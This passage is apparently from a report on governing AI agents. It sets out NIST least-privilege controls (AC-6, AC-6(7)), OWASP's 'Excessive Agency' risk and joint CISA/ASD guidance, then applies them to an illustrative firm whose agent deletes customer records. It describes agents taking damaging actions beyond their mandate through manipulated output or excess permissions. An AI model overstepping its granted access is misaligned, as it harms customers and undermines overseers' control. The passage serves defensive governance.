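NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls used by US federal agencies, covers least privilege in control AC-6. The control limits the access of users and "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that describes an agent well, to what their assigned tasks require. An addition, AC-6(7), requires organisations to review privileges at intervals they choose, because the need for a privilege can change over time. NIST expects the organisation to act if nobody can justify a privilege any longer. The daily query and the test table would provide evidence for such a review.

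NIST is also preparing guidance on applying the catalogue to AI. In NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026), the volume on agents comes last of five, and the series is due for completion in 2027. For now, firms have to work out for themselves how AC-6 applies to agents.

OWASP, a community of software security specialists, publishes a list of the main risks in applications that use language models. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers damaging actions that result from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused it. The root causes it lists are too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. At the illustrative firm, these correspond to the agent's tools, its role and the point at which a person has to approve an action. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 list, according to Infosecurity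 Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The most direct official advice on agents is the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until testing methods mature. The directorate's accompanying summary tells organisations to introduce agents gradually, restrict them to low-risk tasks, and enforce strict privileges with continuous monitoring. In August the directorate added that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make unexpected actions more likely.

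Deleting customer records from a live database is risky, so by this advice the illustrative firm should not begin there. It could let the agent work only on a branch of the database for the first few clean-ups. It could then let the agent propose deletions in production, but only if the number of rows changed outside the mandate stays close to zero.
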